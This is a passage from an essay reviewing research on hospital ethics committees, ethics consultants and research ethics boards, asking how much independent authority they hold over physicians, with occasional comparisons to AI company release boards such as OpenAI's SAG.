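Sometimes doctors do ask an ethics committee for an answer. Shapiro's *Speaking for the Dying* describes a man who came to hospital expecting only stents for his liver and ended up on life-supporting medication. During the night he agreed to a breathing tube, and a few hours later his wife wanted to reverse that decision. The critical care doctor told the family that the team would consult the ethics committee "to make sure that we're doing the right thing", by which the doctor meant following the patient's wishes. The team then asked the committee's chair whether the wife could reverse the decision,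 and spoke to the doctors and nurses who had obtained her husband's consent.

The doctors in Shapiro's case were open about the disagreement and looked for evidence of what the patient wanted. But they framed the question as who had the authority to decide, which the chair could answer without considering whether the treatment was helping him.

In *All God's Mistakes*, another sociologist, Charles Bosk, followed genetic counsellors at a children's hospital, who help parents understand inherited disorders. The counsellors had little authority of their own. They had to discuss life-and-death decisions about pregnancies with parents and other staff but had no power to control those decisions, and Bosk titled one chapter "Counseling as a Mop-Up Service".

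The phrase suggests a specialist who arrives after the important decisions and deals with what is left, such as a distressed family. Doctors can value that service highly and use it often without ever changing a plan because of it. How often people consult an advisory body is therefore weak evidence of its influence. It would be more useful to know at what stage they consult it and what they do when they dislike the advice.

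### How troubling events became ordinary

Daniel Chambliss spent more than ten years doing field research on hospital nurses, and his book *Beyond Caring* (Chambliss, 1996) describes how they "turn the awesome into the routine". Much of this comes from repetition. The first cardiac arrest a nurse handles is a shock, but after dozens it is a procedure, with a known place for the equipment and a known job for each person. Nurses could hardly do the work without this routine, and a patient in cardiac arrest is better off with a nurse who finds it familiar.

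People also get used to things that ought to make them stop and think. In *Beyond Caring*, patients too often become objects of the hospital's bureaucracy. Chambliss worried more that staff would not notice they had a choice than that they would make the wrong one. An ethics committee is little help then, because nobody asks for a consultation about something that seems normal.

In 2005, Patricia Rodney, a Canadian nursing researcher, described a similar process in hospital emergency departments and called it "normalization". Nurses who asked managers for more staff or beds sometimes heard that "it was much worse the other day". Patients waited in the halls for so long that some physicians asked to start treating them there without a nurse's assessment, which violated standards of safe practice. The managers may have been right about the other day, but if people judge each bad day against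 a worse one, the standard can keep falling without anyone deciding to lower it. An AI company could drift in the same way if it judged each model's risks mainly against the previous model's.

In other cases nurses saw the problem clearly but could do nothing about it. In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton coined the term "moral distress" for knowing the right thing to do when the institution makes it nearly impossible. A nurse may be sure that a dying patient should not have another operation, but the surgeon decides. Her problem is a lack of power rather than a moral dilemma, because she has no doubt about what is right. Many of the nurses' moral problems were problems of power like this one, which is why Chambliss found that ethics decisions had become the setting for "political turf battles" between occupational groups.

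An ethicist's analysis can help people who don't know what they ought to do, but it is much less useful to a nurse who already knows and lacks the authority to do it, unless the ethicist will side with her against a surgeon. Canadian researchers found that some emergency nurses worked around their lack of authority by giving patients pain medication to take home without a physician's order. The patients may well have been better off, but because the nurses bent the rule quietly, it stayed in place and the physicians never had to defend it.

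Dianne Bartels, a nurse ethicist who co-chaired a hospital ethics committee in Minnesota in the 1980s, thought that hospital nurses had no trouble speaking up and "just need a place to show up". If she was right, the remedy is partly practical, such as giving nurses a seat on the committee and shifts that let them attend.

Routine can also make it hard to see when anyone makes a decision. Zussman explains that the American law of informed consent assumes treatment comes in separate steps and that the patient can agree to each one. Surgery comes fairly close, since an operation is a distinct event with an identifiable surgeon responsible for it. In most other hospital care, doctors make one small adjustment after another, and they honour informed consent more often as a ritual than in substance. A chapter of Zussman's *Intensive Care* also describes the do-not-resuscitate order, an instruction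 not to try to revive a patient, "as Ritual".

Laws and policies can still change what people do on a ward. According to *Competing Institutions*, a study of law, medicine and family in neonatal intensive care, a law shapes what doctors and nurses do only when somebody makes it a problem for the organisation and creates a point at which staff have to act. During a busy shift, a general right to be consulted is easier to overlook than a form that must be signed before the next drug can be given, though signing the form may also become a formality.

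A model release is like surgery in that it happens on a particular day and somebody has to approve it. Training a model, or gradually using it for more work inside the company, is more like a long stay in intensive care. A reviewer could agree to every small step without ever having a natural opportunity to object to the process as a whole.

### Disputes about ethics, communication and rank

Ethnographers have also studied ethics consultation directly. For *Understanding the Practice of Ethics Consultation* (1997), Kelly, Marshall and colleagues worked at more than one site, which reduces the risk of mistaking one hospital's habits for those of consultants in general.

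Scherer, Alt-Epping and colleagues (2019) studied how the people involved in clinical ethics consultations experienced them. For *Team members perspectives on conflicts in clinical ethics committees*, they observed four consultations without taking part and interviewed 28 participants. McKnight's Long-Term Care News (2019) reported that the researchers were based at the University Medical Center Göttingen in Germany and that the interviewees worked in medical ethics, medicine and nursing.

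Communication problems and conflicts over hierarchy were the main reasons for these consultations. Scherer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which conflict within a team produces differences that its members can't resolve, and these differences prevent them from agreeing on a solution. Unequal rank makes the circle harder to break. A disagreement about treatment may eventually look like an ethical conflict, and the team turns to the ethics committee. But participants found that the committee's members maintained the hierarchy.

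Staff, like consultants, relabel disputes. In Göttingen they brought problems of communication and rank to the committee, regarding them as ethical problems. So a consultant who tells a team that it has a communication problem may be right. But a problem of rank can also look like a problem of communication. If a doctor has understood a nurse's objection and ignored it, better communication won't help.

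Scherer and colleagues recommend keeping team conflicts separate from clinical ethics and sending them to team supervision, a service that helps staff work together. That would let the committee concentrate on the patient, but it might also prevent discussion of rank in the one meeting where rank was affecting the patient's treatment. They also propose that both a physician and a nurse present the case. They hope this would keep physicians from dominating and make the presentation less narrowly factual. In Anspach's terms, the committee would hear about the baby's eye contact as well as the brain scan. The physician would still make the decision, but only after colleagues had heard the other evidence.

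Senior people can discourage disagreement without giving any orders. *Implementing ethics reflection groups in hospitals* is a study of regular staff discussions about ethics, led by trained facilitators. One facilitator described a participant who rolled their eyes at most of what was going on. Some facilitators found that participants with special authority created an atmosphere that discouraged open discussion. But seniority did not always have this effect. One physician said the other clinicians thought of him as "one of them" and were not afraid to talk in front of him.

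Open warnings do not necessarily end avoidance. In *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work*, Essén and Alvesson (2026) examined how people at a university hospital dismissed warnings over a long period. These people looked for some information while avoiding other information, and had to keep justifying this to themselves and to others. An internal inquiry can therefore help an organisation ignore a problem if the people who commission it choose a question with a comfortable answer.

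### The neutral consultant

Many ethicists think a consultant should be neutral and help the parties reach their own decision, for two main reasons. Moral philosophy has no body of settled results comparable to that of medicine, so it is unclear what would make a consultant an expert on the right answer. And people in a pluralistic society hold different, well-considered moral views, so a consultant who announces the answer may be imposing his or her own.

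Gasparetto and colleagues reply that "neutral" can mean four different things:

- Neutrality between the parties means giving each of them a fair hearing.
- Neutrality about arguments means giving transparent reasons, based on evidence and accepted standards.
- Neutrality about values means not favouring any of the moral principles at stake.
- Neutrality about the outcome means not minding what the parties finally do.

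They support fair hearings and transparent reasons, but reject neutrality about values or outcomes if it amounts to moral indifference. They think even a fair hearing has limits, because the consultant's first responsibility is to the patient and may include checking whether a doctor or relative is pursuing a personal interest. They also think consultants may give a personal opinion, provided it is clearly presented as their own.

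Their distinction helps explain why a neutral process can favour the stronger side. Suppose a consultant listens equally carefully to a surgeon and a nurse and takes no position, but the two still disagree. The surgeon's plan then goes ahead by default, because the surgeon was already in charge. The surgeon knows this, and so has less reason to compromise than the nurse.

Defenders of mediation can answer that mediators are supposed to look for outcomes that meet ethical and legal standards as well as for a good process, as Gasparetto and colleagues acknowledge. An advisory consultant can also only persuade, and a doctor who has just lost an argument in public may not ask for another consultation. On this view, the consultant's job is to help people change their minds without humiliation, and one who issued stern verdicts that everyone ignored would be doing it badly.

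*Living bioethics, clinical ethics committees and children's consent to heart surgery* supports this defence. Even a court can only authorise treatment; it can't compel a clinician to give it. An advisory committee can still explain why it is not persuaded, suggest another option, return to an overlooked value, or propose delaying a non-urgent decision. Clinicians may then become comfortable with a decision they had at first rejected. After one intensive meeting, a senior doctor on the committee said, "As always, I'm changed", and planned to use what they had heard in their clinical work.

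Mediation can change what doctors do, and a consultant may have addressed the issue even if there was no open clash. Mediation becomes evasion when the consultant thinks a plan is clearly wrong and doesn't say so, or when the same side gives way every time. An observer would have to follow a consultant through a series of disputes to find this out, because any single compromise may be reasonable.

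The consultant's position raises another doubt about neutrality. *Developing Organizational Diversity Statements Through Dialogical Clinical Ethics Support* describes ethicists whom a healthcare organisation hired to lead staff discussions and help write a diversity statement. Because the organisation was paying them, they had an interest in reaching a result that satisfied it. This work is very different from handling a bedside dispute, but hospitals often employ their ethicists too. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's SAG because the company's leadership appoints its members.

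### A "sociological oxymoron"

In 1998 Bosk and the paediatrician Joel Frader published an essay that called institutional ethics committees a "sociological oxymoron" and an "empirical black box". The first phrase draws on sociologists' traditional description of a profession as an occupation that controls its own work and judges its own members' mistakes, with medicine as the standard example. An ethics committee brings in nurses, clergy and other outsiders to examine doctors' decisions, inside a hospital that depends on those doctors. The committee can be a significant check on the doctors only if they have given up much of the control that makes them a profession.

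The "black box" was the lack of evidence about what committees did in practice. Bosk and Frader argued that membership affects who can speak, whose opinion counts and which concerns people accept as ethical. Knowing that a hospital has an ethics committee therefore tells us very little unless we also know who serves on it "and under what authority".

The oxymoron charge explains well why doctors might welcome a committee that never gets in their way, but it goes too far as a claim about what is possible, because professions do sometimes lose control over part of their work. Doctors strongly resisted informed consent at first, according to Zussman, but courts and legislatures imposed it. Research ethics boards at American universities, where Stark did fieldwork, can refuse to approve a professor's study. In both cases the authority came from outside the profession. Bosk and Frader's argument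 is most convincing for a committee that has no outside authority behind it and relies on the goodwill of the people it reviews.

### How far the findings extend

Fieldwork can show how something happens, but it is a poor guide to how often. Anspach studied two units, Zussman two more, and Scherer and colleagues only four consultations. Anspach's figure of 41% describes 75 cases involving very sick babies, so it would be wrong to apply it to hospital decisions in general, most of which are far less difficult. To estimate how common these patterns are, researchers need larger samples, such as the written consultation records that Hauschildt and De Vries analysed.

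The choice of sites may also bias the findings. The genetic counsellors had invited Bosk to study their clinic, and a group that invites study may be unusually reflective or unusually unhappy with its position. Researchers also bring their own expectations. Times Higher Education's *What Would You Do?*, a review of a later book by Bosk, quotes his remark that ethnographers cultivate an ironic voice and a debunking spirit. A sociologist who hopes to find a gap between ideals and practice in a hospital will probably find one, since every workplace has such gaps, and may pay less attention to the meetings at which a committee changed a doctor's mind.

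The evidence is also old, and doctors may no longer treat nurses, parents or ethicists as they did in the 1980s. Zussman finished his observations in 1989, and Anspach had published results from her units by 1987. Medical customs can change a great deal in less time than has passed since then. In a 1961 survey, 88% of physicians said they generally did not tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 98% said their general policy was to tell them.

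Recent studies suggest that deference to senior doctors persists in at least some places. The Göttingen findings date from 2019, and *Perception of the Ethical Climate Among Hospital Employees*, a 2026 study at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia, found that staff resolved ethical conflicts through the team's traditional hierarchy more than through the institution's guidelines. Nurses who could not settle a problem themselves discussed it mainly within their department, then went to the head nurse or a doctor. Residents (doctors in specialist training) raised conflicts at morning meetings, where the leading doctor had the final say. Senior doctors also carried the legal and ethical responsibility, which one resident said allowed junior doctors to "not stand behind the decision" if it went against their beliefs. Deference benefited those who deferred because they could disagree privately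 without having to answer for what happened to the patient.

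## Consultation records, interviews, surveys and trials in hospitals

Sociologists had theories about how ethics consultation affects doctors' authority, but nobody went back to test them for about fifteen years, while consultants worked to turn their field into a profession. In *Reinforcing medical authority*, Hauschildt and De Vries (2020) tested these theories using records of ethics consultations at one large US hospital from 2011 to mid-2015, rather than by observing meetings. They asked what kind of problem each consultation addressed and how the consultants tried to resolve it.

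Most of the problems were disagreements about treatment between clinicians and patients or their surrogates (the people who decide for patients who can't), rather than new ethical dilemmas of the classic kind. Consultations typically focused on improving communication rather than working out what anyone was obliged to do. When the two sides still disagreed, the proposed solution most often rested on a technical clinical judgement. Hauschildt and De Vries concluded that consultation reinforced physicians' authority over both patients' care and the ethical decisions about it.

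Suppose a daughter wants her father to stay on a ventilator and his doctors want to stop. The consultant arranges a meeting, where the doctors explain the prognosis again in plainer words. That may resolve the disagreement if she hadn't understood how ill he was. If she does understand and still disagrees, the consultant may point out that doctors need not provide treatment that can't work. But the doctors judge whether it can work, so even though the daughter has had a fair hearing, the people she disagreed with have made the decision.

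Some disputes depend on medical facts, and a family's wishes don't change whether a treatment works. But, as Zussman found in intensive care, calling a treatment futile can involve a moral judgement as well as a medical one, and a consultant's note may not separate the two.

In the Göttingen fieldwork the main conflicts were within the clinical team, while in these records they were mostly between clinicians and families. Disputes between nurses and surgeons may have been rare at this hospital. Or perhaps nurses did not ask for consultations, or consultants did not mention rank in a document that the surgeon would read.

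### Who asks for a consultation

The best national figures come from two surveys of American general hospitals. Fox and two colleagues ran the first in 1999–2000 and published it in 2007. For the follow-up, reported in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) drew a random sample of 600 hospitals, oversampling large ones, and weighted the answers to represent the whole country. Between March 2017 and September 2018 they sought answers from the person most active in ethics at each hospital, and 77% of the hospitals took part. The answers are self-reports, probably from memory, by people with some interest in making their service look good.

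On paper, consultations are easy to request. Every active service said that anyone involved in a case could request one. Only 2.4% required the attending physician's permission, down from 9% in the first survey. About 55% required someone to notify the attending physician, down from 76%, so many services have a looser rule than Orr and Shelton's. The share required to notify the patient or surrogate before a consultation fell further, from 59% in 2000 to 25% in the second survey.

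In practice, doctors make most of the consultation requests in at least some hospitals. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) analysed all 243 consultations at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, from September 2008 to December 2019. Doctors requested 197 of them, relatives 23, nurses 12 and patients one. Nurses may have prompted some of the doctors' requests.

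The share of consultation requests made by nurses varies between units. In one set of paediatric consultations that Kusterbeck describes, nurses made 16% of all requests but half of those from neonatal intensive care, the setting of Anspach's study.

A written right to request a consultation is also of little use to people who don't know they have it. Ana Iltis, who directs a bioethics centre at Wake Forest University, knows of several cases in which a patient tried to request a consultation and was told that only an attending physician could. Iltis says in Relias Media's *Survey* that this might not have been the hospital's policy, but that patients and other clinicians are at a serious disadvantage if the culture works that way. Fox's informants could have described their rules accurately without knowing about conversations like these.

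### What three cases a year implies

In the second survey, 86% of hospitals had a consultation service, compared with 81% in 2000. But 14% of those services had handled no cases in the previous year, so about 74% of hospitals had an active one. The median service handled three cases a year, the same as in 2000. The mean was 17 because a few services were very busy, including one that reported 750 cases.

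| Beds | Share of US general hospitals | Hospitals with a service | Median cases a year, per service | Services with no cases that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 50.1% | 76.0% | 1 | 27.3% |
| 100–199 | 21.2% | 96.1% | 4 | 7.1% |
| 200–299 | 11.8% | 97.6% | 6 | 3.1% |
| 300–399 | 6.9% | 95.6% | 14 | 0% |
| 400–499 | 3.8% | 97.7% | 26.5 | 0% |
| 500 or more | 6.2% | 97.9% | 32 | 0% |

Fox and colleagues estimate that consultations nationwide almost doubled between the surveys, from 35,000 to 68,000 a year. Nearly all the growth was in hospitals with at least 400 beds. Multiplying the number of services in each size group by their average caseload shows that these hospitals, about a tenth of the total, now handle almost half of all consultations.

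The median is low partly because half of American general hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. These hospitals have fewer patients and may send their sickest ones elsewhere. Hospitals with 500 beds or more averaged 74.5 consultations a year, about 44 times the average of 1.7 in those with fewer than 100. Size doesn't fully explain this difference, because large hospitals also hold far more consultations per bed.

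Counting the cases that never reach an ethics consultant requires looking for ethical problems on the wards without waiting for a request. In *Frequency of Ethical Issues on a Hospitalist Teaching Service*, ethicists did this for 270 patients of hospitalists, doctors who specialise in the care of hospital inpatients. After settling disagreements about borderline cases, they found 113 ethical issues among 77 of the patients (28.5%). Only five patients had already had a formal ethics consultation.

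Some of the others may have had a consultation later. The ethicists were also looking for issues, so they probably noticed some that a busy team could settle in a minute. But even if only one in ten of the 77 cases deserved a formal consultation, that would be seven or eight from a single teaching service during the study, more than twice as many as the median ethics service sees in a year.

The evidence from Aachen is different because it follows one hospital through a change in its arrangements. At first its ethics service received between two and six requests a year. In 2011 intensive care teams began to hold ethics rounds, in which the whole team discussed the ethical side of each patient's care, usually with an ethicist present. Requests rose to between 20 and 30 a year, more than 80% of them from intensive care. The service was also new and becoming better known, so the rounds may not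 explain the whole increase. It is much more likely that people had begun to recognise ethical disputes in intensive care and knew whom to call than that the disputes themselves had multiplied several times over.

In Relias Media's *Number of Ethics Consults Could Be Tip of Iceberg*, Douglas Diekema, a physician and bioethicist at Seattle Children's Hospital, suggests other reasons why clinicians don't call an ethicist. A doctor who sees a failing kidney knows to call a kidney specialist, but may see no clear sign that it is time to call an ethicist. Some clinicians also feel that calling one means admitting they don't know enough about ethics.

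A low number of requests may also mean that there are few disputes. The paediatric service in Kusterbeck's account received about two requests a year, and some researchers think that children's hospitals involve families earlier and communicate better, which may prevent disputes. A caseload of two or three therefore can't show whether people in a hospital agree or have stopped raising objections. This should be less of a problem for AI release boards where company rules require every covered model to go to them.

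### Who the consultants are and what they advise

Physicians make up 24% of the people who do ethics consultations in US hospitals, and nurses 23%. Social workers, chaplains and administrators each account for about a tenth. Only 2% are described as ethicists, and fewer than 3% are philosophers. So the typical consultant is a clinician who does ethics consultations alongside other work. A physician on the committee may find it easier to get another physician to listen, but also has to work with that colleague on other cases.

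Few ethics consultants get much practice. The median service had seven people who had done a consultation in the past year, and about four of them took part in each case. With three cases a year, each person would handle fewer than two. Only 8% had a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41% had taught themselves without formal supervision. An experienced surgeon has often been through many more end-of-life disputes than such a consultant, which gives the consultant a respectable reason to defer when they disagree.

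On average, however, consultation services recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable options in 50%, and made no recommendation in 4%, down from 13% in 2000. This counts against the idea that consultants merely help people talk. But the survey figures don't show how often the single course recommended was what the attending physician already planned.

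The consultants also hear more from staff than from patients. About 91% of services often or always spoke one-on-one with clinicians, while 70% did so with patients or family members and 63% often or always saw the patient in person. Some patients are unconscious and have no relatives nearby. Even so, in an appreciable number of cases the consultant learns the patient's or family's views from the people who disagree with them.

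Consultants in Aachen start by helping the parties reach their own solution and do not normally offer a verdict. They may give a recommendation if someone asks for one, and they are supposed to step in if the parties settle on an option that is clearly incompatible with widely accepted ethical principles. Schmitz and colleagues found recommendations in 131 of the 236 cases where the records showed the outcome. Someone had asked for a recommendation in all 131, and the consultants never stepped in because a solution was ethically unsupportable.

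There may have been no solution that bad in those eleven years. The standard is high, and the presence of an ethicist may have kept people from proposing anything outrageous. Or consultants who prefer agreement may rarely see a colleague's plan as clearly wrong. The service filled in its own case forms, so if a consultant kept quiet about doubts, the form would probably look the same as if there had been none.

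Consultations were more likely to end in a recommendation when a physician requested them than when anyone else did. Participants asked for a recommendation less often when there was a personal conflict or when relatives were in the meeting. When the consultants met with relatives and did not go on to a formal consultation, only 17% of cases ended in a recommendation, compared with 90% of formal consultations. Mediation may have made advice unnecessary in these meetings, but the service still gave its opinion least often in the setting where relatives were present.

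### How ethicists try to gain authority

Clinical ethicists want to support staff and also to act as watchdogs who keep medical decisions ethical. Will Schupmann, then a sociology doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, interviewed 31 of them across the United States in 2021 to find out how far they had succeeded as watchdogs. Schupmann reported in a 2023 paper that they had met obstacles with three ways a new profession can establish itself: acquiring expertise, securing administrative authority and building trust.

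Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?*, a summary of the interviews, describes ethicists who had to prove their expertise before certain clinicians would listen. Those without medical training had a harder time, since clinicians often saw them as outsiders. One of them usually asked a colleague who was both a clinician and an ethicist to deliver recommendations to doctors. This is a sensible way to get good advice across, but an ethicist who does it is accepting that doctors will judge the advice partly by who gives it.

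Ethicists' administrative authority depended on the hospital. Some ethicists received hundreds of requests a year, and clinicians, administrators and lawyers deferred to their expertise. Others had few requests, little institutional support and trouble getting anyone to follow their recommendations. At some hospitals, physicians tended to follow a patient's surrogate or the risk managers, who try to protect the hospital from legal claims. They were willing to accept limits on their judgement, but preferred those limits to come from someone who could help them avoid lawsuits.

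Hospital lawyers could also strengthen an ethicist's position. Some routinely brought in the ethicist when a clinician asked for legal guidance, and the three worked out a solution together. This lets the ethicist hear about disputes that the clinician might never have brought to an ethics committee.

Trust was the most awkward of the three because an ethicist who relied on it to challenge a physician could lose it. One ethicist considered taking a concern to the hospital's chief medical officer, but worried that the attending physician might not call ethics again. Another began consultations by reassuring the team that physicians still made the final decision. These ethicists had good reason to be careful, since a consultant whom nobody calls can't help any patients, and ethicists were already struggling with a reputation as the "ethics police". But if ethicists always give way so that they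 will be called again, their relationship with physicians never helps a patient whose doctor objects.

Doctors can limit ethics consultations without a formal veto. Fox and colleagues found that very few hospitals require the attending physician's permission for a consultation, yet an ethicist in Schupmann's study knew of a department chair who told clinicians never to call ethics. Some nurses said they had wanted to call earlier but the attending physician had discouraged them. Another nurse called to report concerns about inadequate informed consent and feared losing her job.

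These accounts all come from ethicists, who may underestimate how often a physician had good grounds to reject their advice. The thirty-one interviews can't establish how common each experience is, but they do show that hospitals with similar formal arrangements can differ greatly in practice. We therefore can't treat Hauschildt and De Vries's single hospital as typical of the whole country, or assume that no hospital ethicist has real influence.

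### Why some clinicians stay away

For *Hospital Ethics Committees and Consultants*, Weiss Goitiandia, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) interviewed 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres about working with ethics committees on end-of-life decisions. Some saw the committees as having limited use. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians’ Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful*, lists their reasons: consultations took too much time and work and might not produce a clear way forward, nobody had to follow the committee's decisions, and committees seemed to care mainly about hospital policy and the law, which some clinicians took to mean protecting the hospital from liability.

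The complaint about enforcement comes from doctors and nurses, the people whose freedom an advisory committee is supposed to protect. Their example was a do-not-resuscitate order that doctors issue without the patient's or family's agreement. An ethicist may recommend such an order, but a clinician who disagrees can still attempt resuscitation when the patient's heart stops. A clinician who wants the committee's backing against a family or a colleague may get little help from it.

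Others want backing and are annoyed when they don't get it. Jordan Potter, who directs ethics at a hospital network in Indianapolis, says some people request a consultation expecting a rubber stamp for what the team already wants. They may expect the ethicist to override a patient's wishes, for example. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* reports a staff survey at another academic medical centre. Among people who would not request another consultation, the reasons included disagreeing with the recommendations and not getting specific ones.

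Some staff were unhappy with the advice, which is evidence that ethics consultants do not always agree with the people who call them. The same answers suggest that this independence can discourage requests. Where requests are voluntary, some people will stop calling after consultants disagree with them, and later records will contain fewer of their cases.

Neither set of interviews shows how often physicians follow ethics advice. That figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because consultants who recommend only what the doctor will accept could have nearly all of their advice followed.

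### What the randomised trials measured

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because chance, rather than a doctor's willingness to call, determines which patients get a consultation. *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting* (Schneiderman, Gilmer and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial of 551 patients in the adult intensive care units of seven US hospitals. Each patient's care had already led to a conflict over values. The researchers assigned 278 patients to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to receive usual care.

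Mortality did not differ between the groups. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group spent on average 2.95 fewer days in hospital, 1.44 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Comparing only the patients who died could be misleading if consultation changed who died, but the similar death rates make that less likely. In interviews afterwards, 87% of the physicians, nurses, patients and surrogates agreed that the consultations had been helpful.

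*Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2014) reports on a more proactive ethics intervention, which began without waiting for a conflict, in one intensive care unit between October 2007 and February 2010. Any English-speaking adult who had spent at least five days in the unit could take part. The intervention was given to 174 patients, and another 210 served as controls. It did not significantly reduce nonbeneficial treatment or the length of stay. One plausible reason is that a long stay is a poor sign of a dispute, and an ethicist can change little when a patient's family and doctors already agree.

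Together, the trials suggest that consultation can shorten the treatment of dying patients when there is already a conflict, and that sending an ethicist to every long-stay patient is less useful. The first trial is good evidence that consultation can change care, but much weaker evidence that consultants are independent of physicians, because physicians may have wanted the same change.

In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes where the doctors want to stop treatment and the family wants to continue, a consultant who always supported the doctors would probably reduce the number of days on a ventilator. A consultant who examined each case and sided with the family in 30 of them might reduce it by less, and so look less effective on this measure. Potter gives the example of a consultant who correctly decides that the team must honour a patient's known wish for aggressive treatment. In a trial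 that counts days of treatment, that decision would count as a failure.

The measure has some value, because days on a ventilator can be miserable for a patient who is going to die anyway, and many families would be glad to have spared a relative a few of them. But calling the treatment "nonbeneficial" assumes that it doesn't benefit the patient, which the family and the doctors may have been arguing about. In *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of 48 studies, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) note that ethicists have criticised measures of both nonbeneficial treatment and cost-effectiveness for failing to capture what patients value. Critical care societies have nonetheless recommended consultation to prevent inappropriate treatment. Researchers who adopt that goal are measuring whether ethicists help achieve what many intensive care doctors already want.

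### What satisfied users can and cannot tell us

In Bell and colleagues' review, the most common kind of outcome was quality, which includes satisfaction and was measured in 31 of the 48 studies. Few of the 48 used validated tools. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, a systematic review, found that positive opinions generally outweighed negative ones, except in one study where two-thirds of physicians had a negative impression. Most respondents were staff, and only a minority of studies asked patients or families. In some studies, committee members judged the effect of their own work.

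A doctor may give the service a high score because the consultant changed their mind or because the consultant agreed with them from the start. Nurses may be less satisfied when a consultation leaves the physician's plan in place. In the staff survey at the academic medical centre, nurses gave the service a median effectiveness rating of 61 out of 100, compared with 71 from physicians. Scores varied widely within each group and overlapped between them, so the gap is weak evidence at best.

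In the second national survey, only 19% of hospitals had a formal process for evaluating their consultation service, down from 28% in 2000. A quarter of those that described their process relied entirely on team or committee members reviewing past consultations among themselves.

Researchers could test independence more directly by recording the attending physician's plan before the consultation, having the consultant write down a private opinion before meeting the team, and comparing both with the final recommendation and the care the patient received. The important cases would be those in which the consultant initially disagreed with the physician. If consultants usually moved towards the physician's opinion without learning any new facts, that would be evidence of deference. If they kept their opinions but physicians ignored them, the problem would be a lack of authority.

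## Observation of research ethics boards, which can refuse approval

Under US federal rules, officials at a university or hospital may cancel a study that the research ethics board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has refused. This rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*. The Food and Drug Administration has the same rule for the research it regulates, in eCFR's *Review by institution*. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive can approve or block a model release whatever the SAG advises.

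Researchers also have little chance of getting a refusal reversed. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of boards at 34 American institutions. In *The Ethics Police?* (2011), he points out that people can take a complaint about a police officer to a higher authority, but researchers have no established way to appeal against a research ethics board. A researcher can't ignore a refusal the way a physician can ignore an ethicist's advice, and has to persuade the board, change the study or give it up.

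The board's power is much weaker once a study begins. British boards, called research ethics committees, do little or no checking of the studies they approve, according to the sociologist Hedgecoe in *Trust and regulatory organizations*. Some American boards audit a small number of approved studies. Members therefore have to judge in advance whether a researcher will keep the promises in the application.

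### More changes than refusals

*Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* reports that the military's research ethics board considered 329 proposals between 2013 and 2015. The board authorised 302, 44% of them only after changes, and rejected 19 (about 6%). A preparatory review had already turned away another 13 for unfixable flaws. *The stipulations of one institutional review board* (2004) covers 124 submissions to a community hospital's board over five years. That board approved 19 (15%) without asking for anything, and most of its demands concerned consent forms.

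Both boards used their power mainly to change studies rather than stop them, though they are only two boards and one of them is unusual. The chair of a board that reviewed mostly low-risk social science told Klitzman that it could forbid a study, "but we've never done that".

The power to refuse approval can affect research even when a board rarely uses it. Researchers can't start without approval, so they have a strong reason to accept the changes a board asks for. Some also avoid proposals they expect the board to refuse, and those studies never appear in the board's figures. One of Klitzman's interviewees said that faculty had learned to stay away from vulnerable groups, and that nobody could study bullying by simply watching a schoolyard.

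### Whose knowledge counts

Laura Stark observed and recorded the meetings of three American boards and interviewed a national sample of board chairs. After six boards turned her down, she went back to chairs who had seemed especially keen to help during the interviews, so her three boards may be more open and self-confident than most.

Stark (2011), in *Behind Closed Doors*, describes how board members establish who knows most about the matter at hand. They offer what she calls warrants, which are reasons for others to accept what they say. A warrant can be a published fact or something from a member's working or private life. Suppose a board is discussing whether a long interview would exhaust cancer patients. The board may give more weight to the opinion of a member who has nursed such patients than to a statistician's, and it may also give some weight to the opinion of a member whose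 father had cancer.

The boards' votes were almost always unanimous, and the most serious dissent Stark saw was an abstention. She told Inside Higher Ed that members usually arrived with disagreements and reached genuine consensus, and that the main question was who counted as an expert and spoke persuasively. The power to refuse approval therefore doesn't stop members from deferring to others, though they may defer to the colleague who seems to know the applicant's field instead of to the applicant.

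The minutes then present the board as having a single opinion, which makes it hard to find out later who gave way. But Stark observes that members also feel free to propose harsher measures when nobody can hold them individually accountable. Brian Hunt, who chairs the board at Wheaton College in the United States, quotes this observation in *Behind Closed Doors, Part 2* (Hunt, 2012) and regards the anonymity as a strength of the system. A hospital ethicist who writes a critical note in a patient's chart does not have that anonymity.

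### How old decisions shape new ones

Federal rules use vague terms such as "risk" and "benefit", which each board has to interpret. Members do this by comparing a new study with ones they have already handled. Stark calls the resulting rules of thumb "local precedents". They help a board treat similar studies alike over the years, even if a board at another university treats them differently.

Following precedent also saves work, which makes it a form of routinization. A board that once had trouble with a study of prisoners will examine the next one closely, but it may quickly approve a study of employees, whatever its risks, if it has never had trouble with one. Stark advises applicants to cite similar studies to show members that the proposal has precedents.

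### Competence on paper

Board members paid seemingly disproportionate attention to typing errors. One applicant's misuse of the word "principal" annoyed a member. Members could not watch the researcher at work, so they judged the application form. Stark explains that they were looking for signs of a careful person who would not give a patient the wrong dose or leave too much to students.

Board members could also rely on their personal knowledge of an investigator. On one of Stark's boards, a psychologist supported an investigator who needed to stretch the rules to recruit the right people for her study. He told his colleagues that he was comfortable with this partly because "she's very conscientious". The chair accepted that the government might later tell the board it had been wrong, but the members knowingly took that risk because they trusted her.

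A researcher who fills in a form carelessly may well be careless in a clinic too. But a well-funded laboratory can pay someone to write a perfect application, and a good researcher may write badly in a second language. One member of a British board worried about an applicant who might be excellent at filling in forms but "a complete muppet when it comes to research". Hedgecoe did not try to test whether the signs board members relied on predicted how researchers behaved.

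### A survey of psychiatric patients

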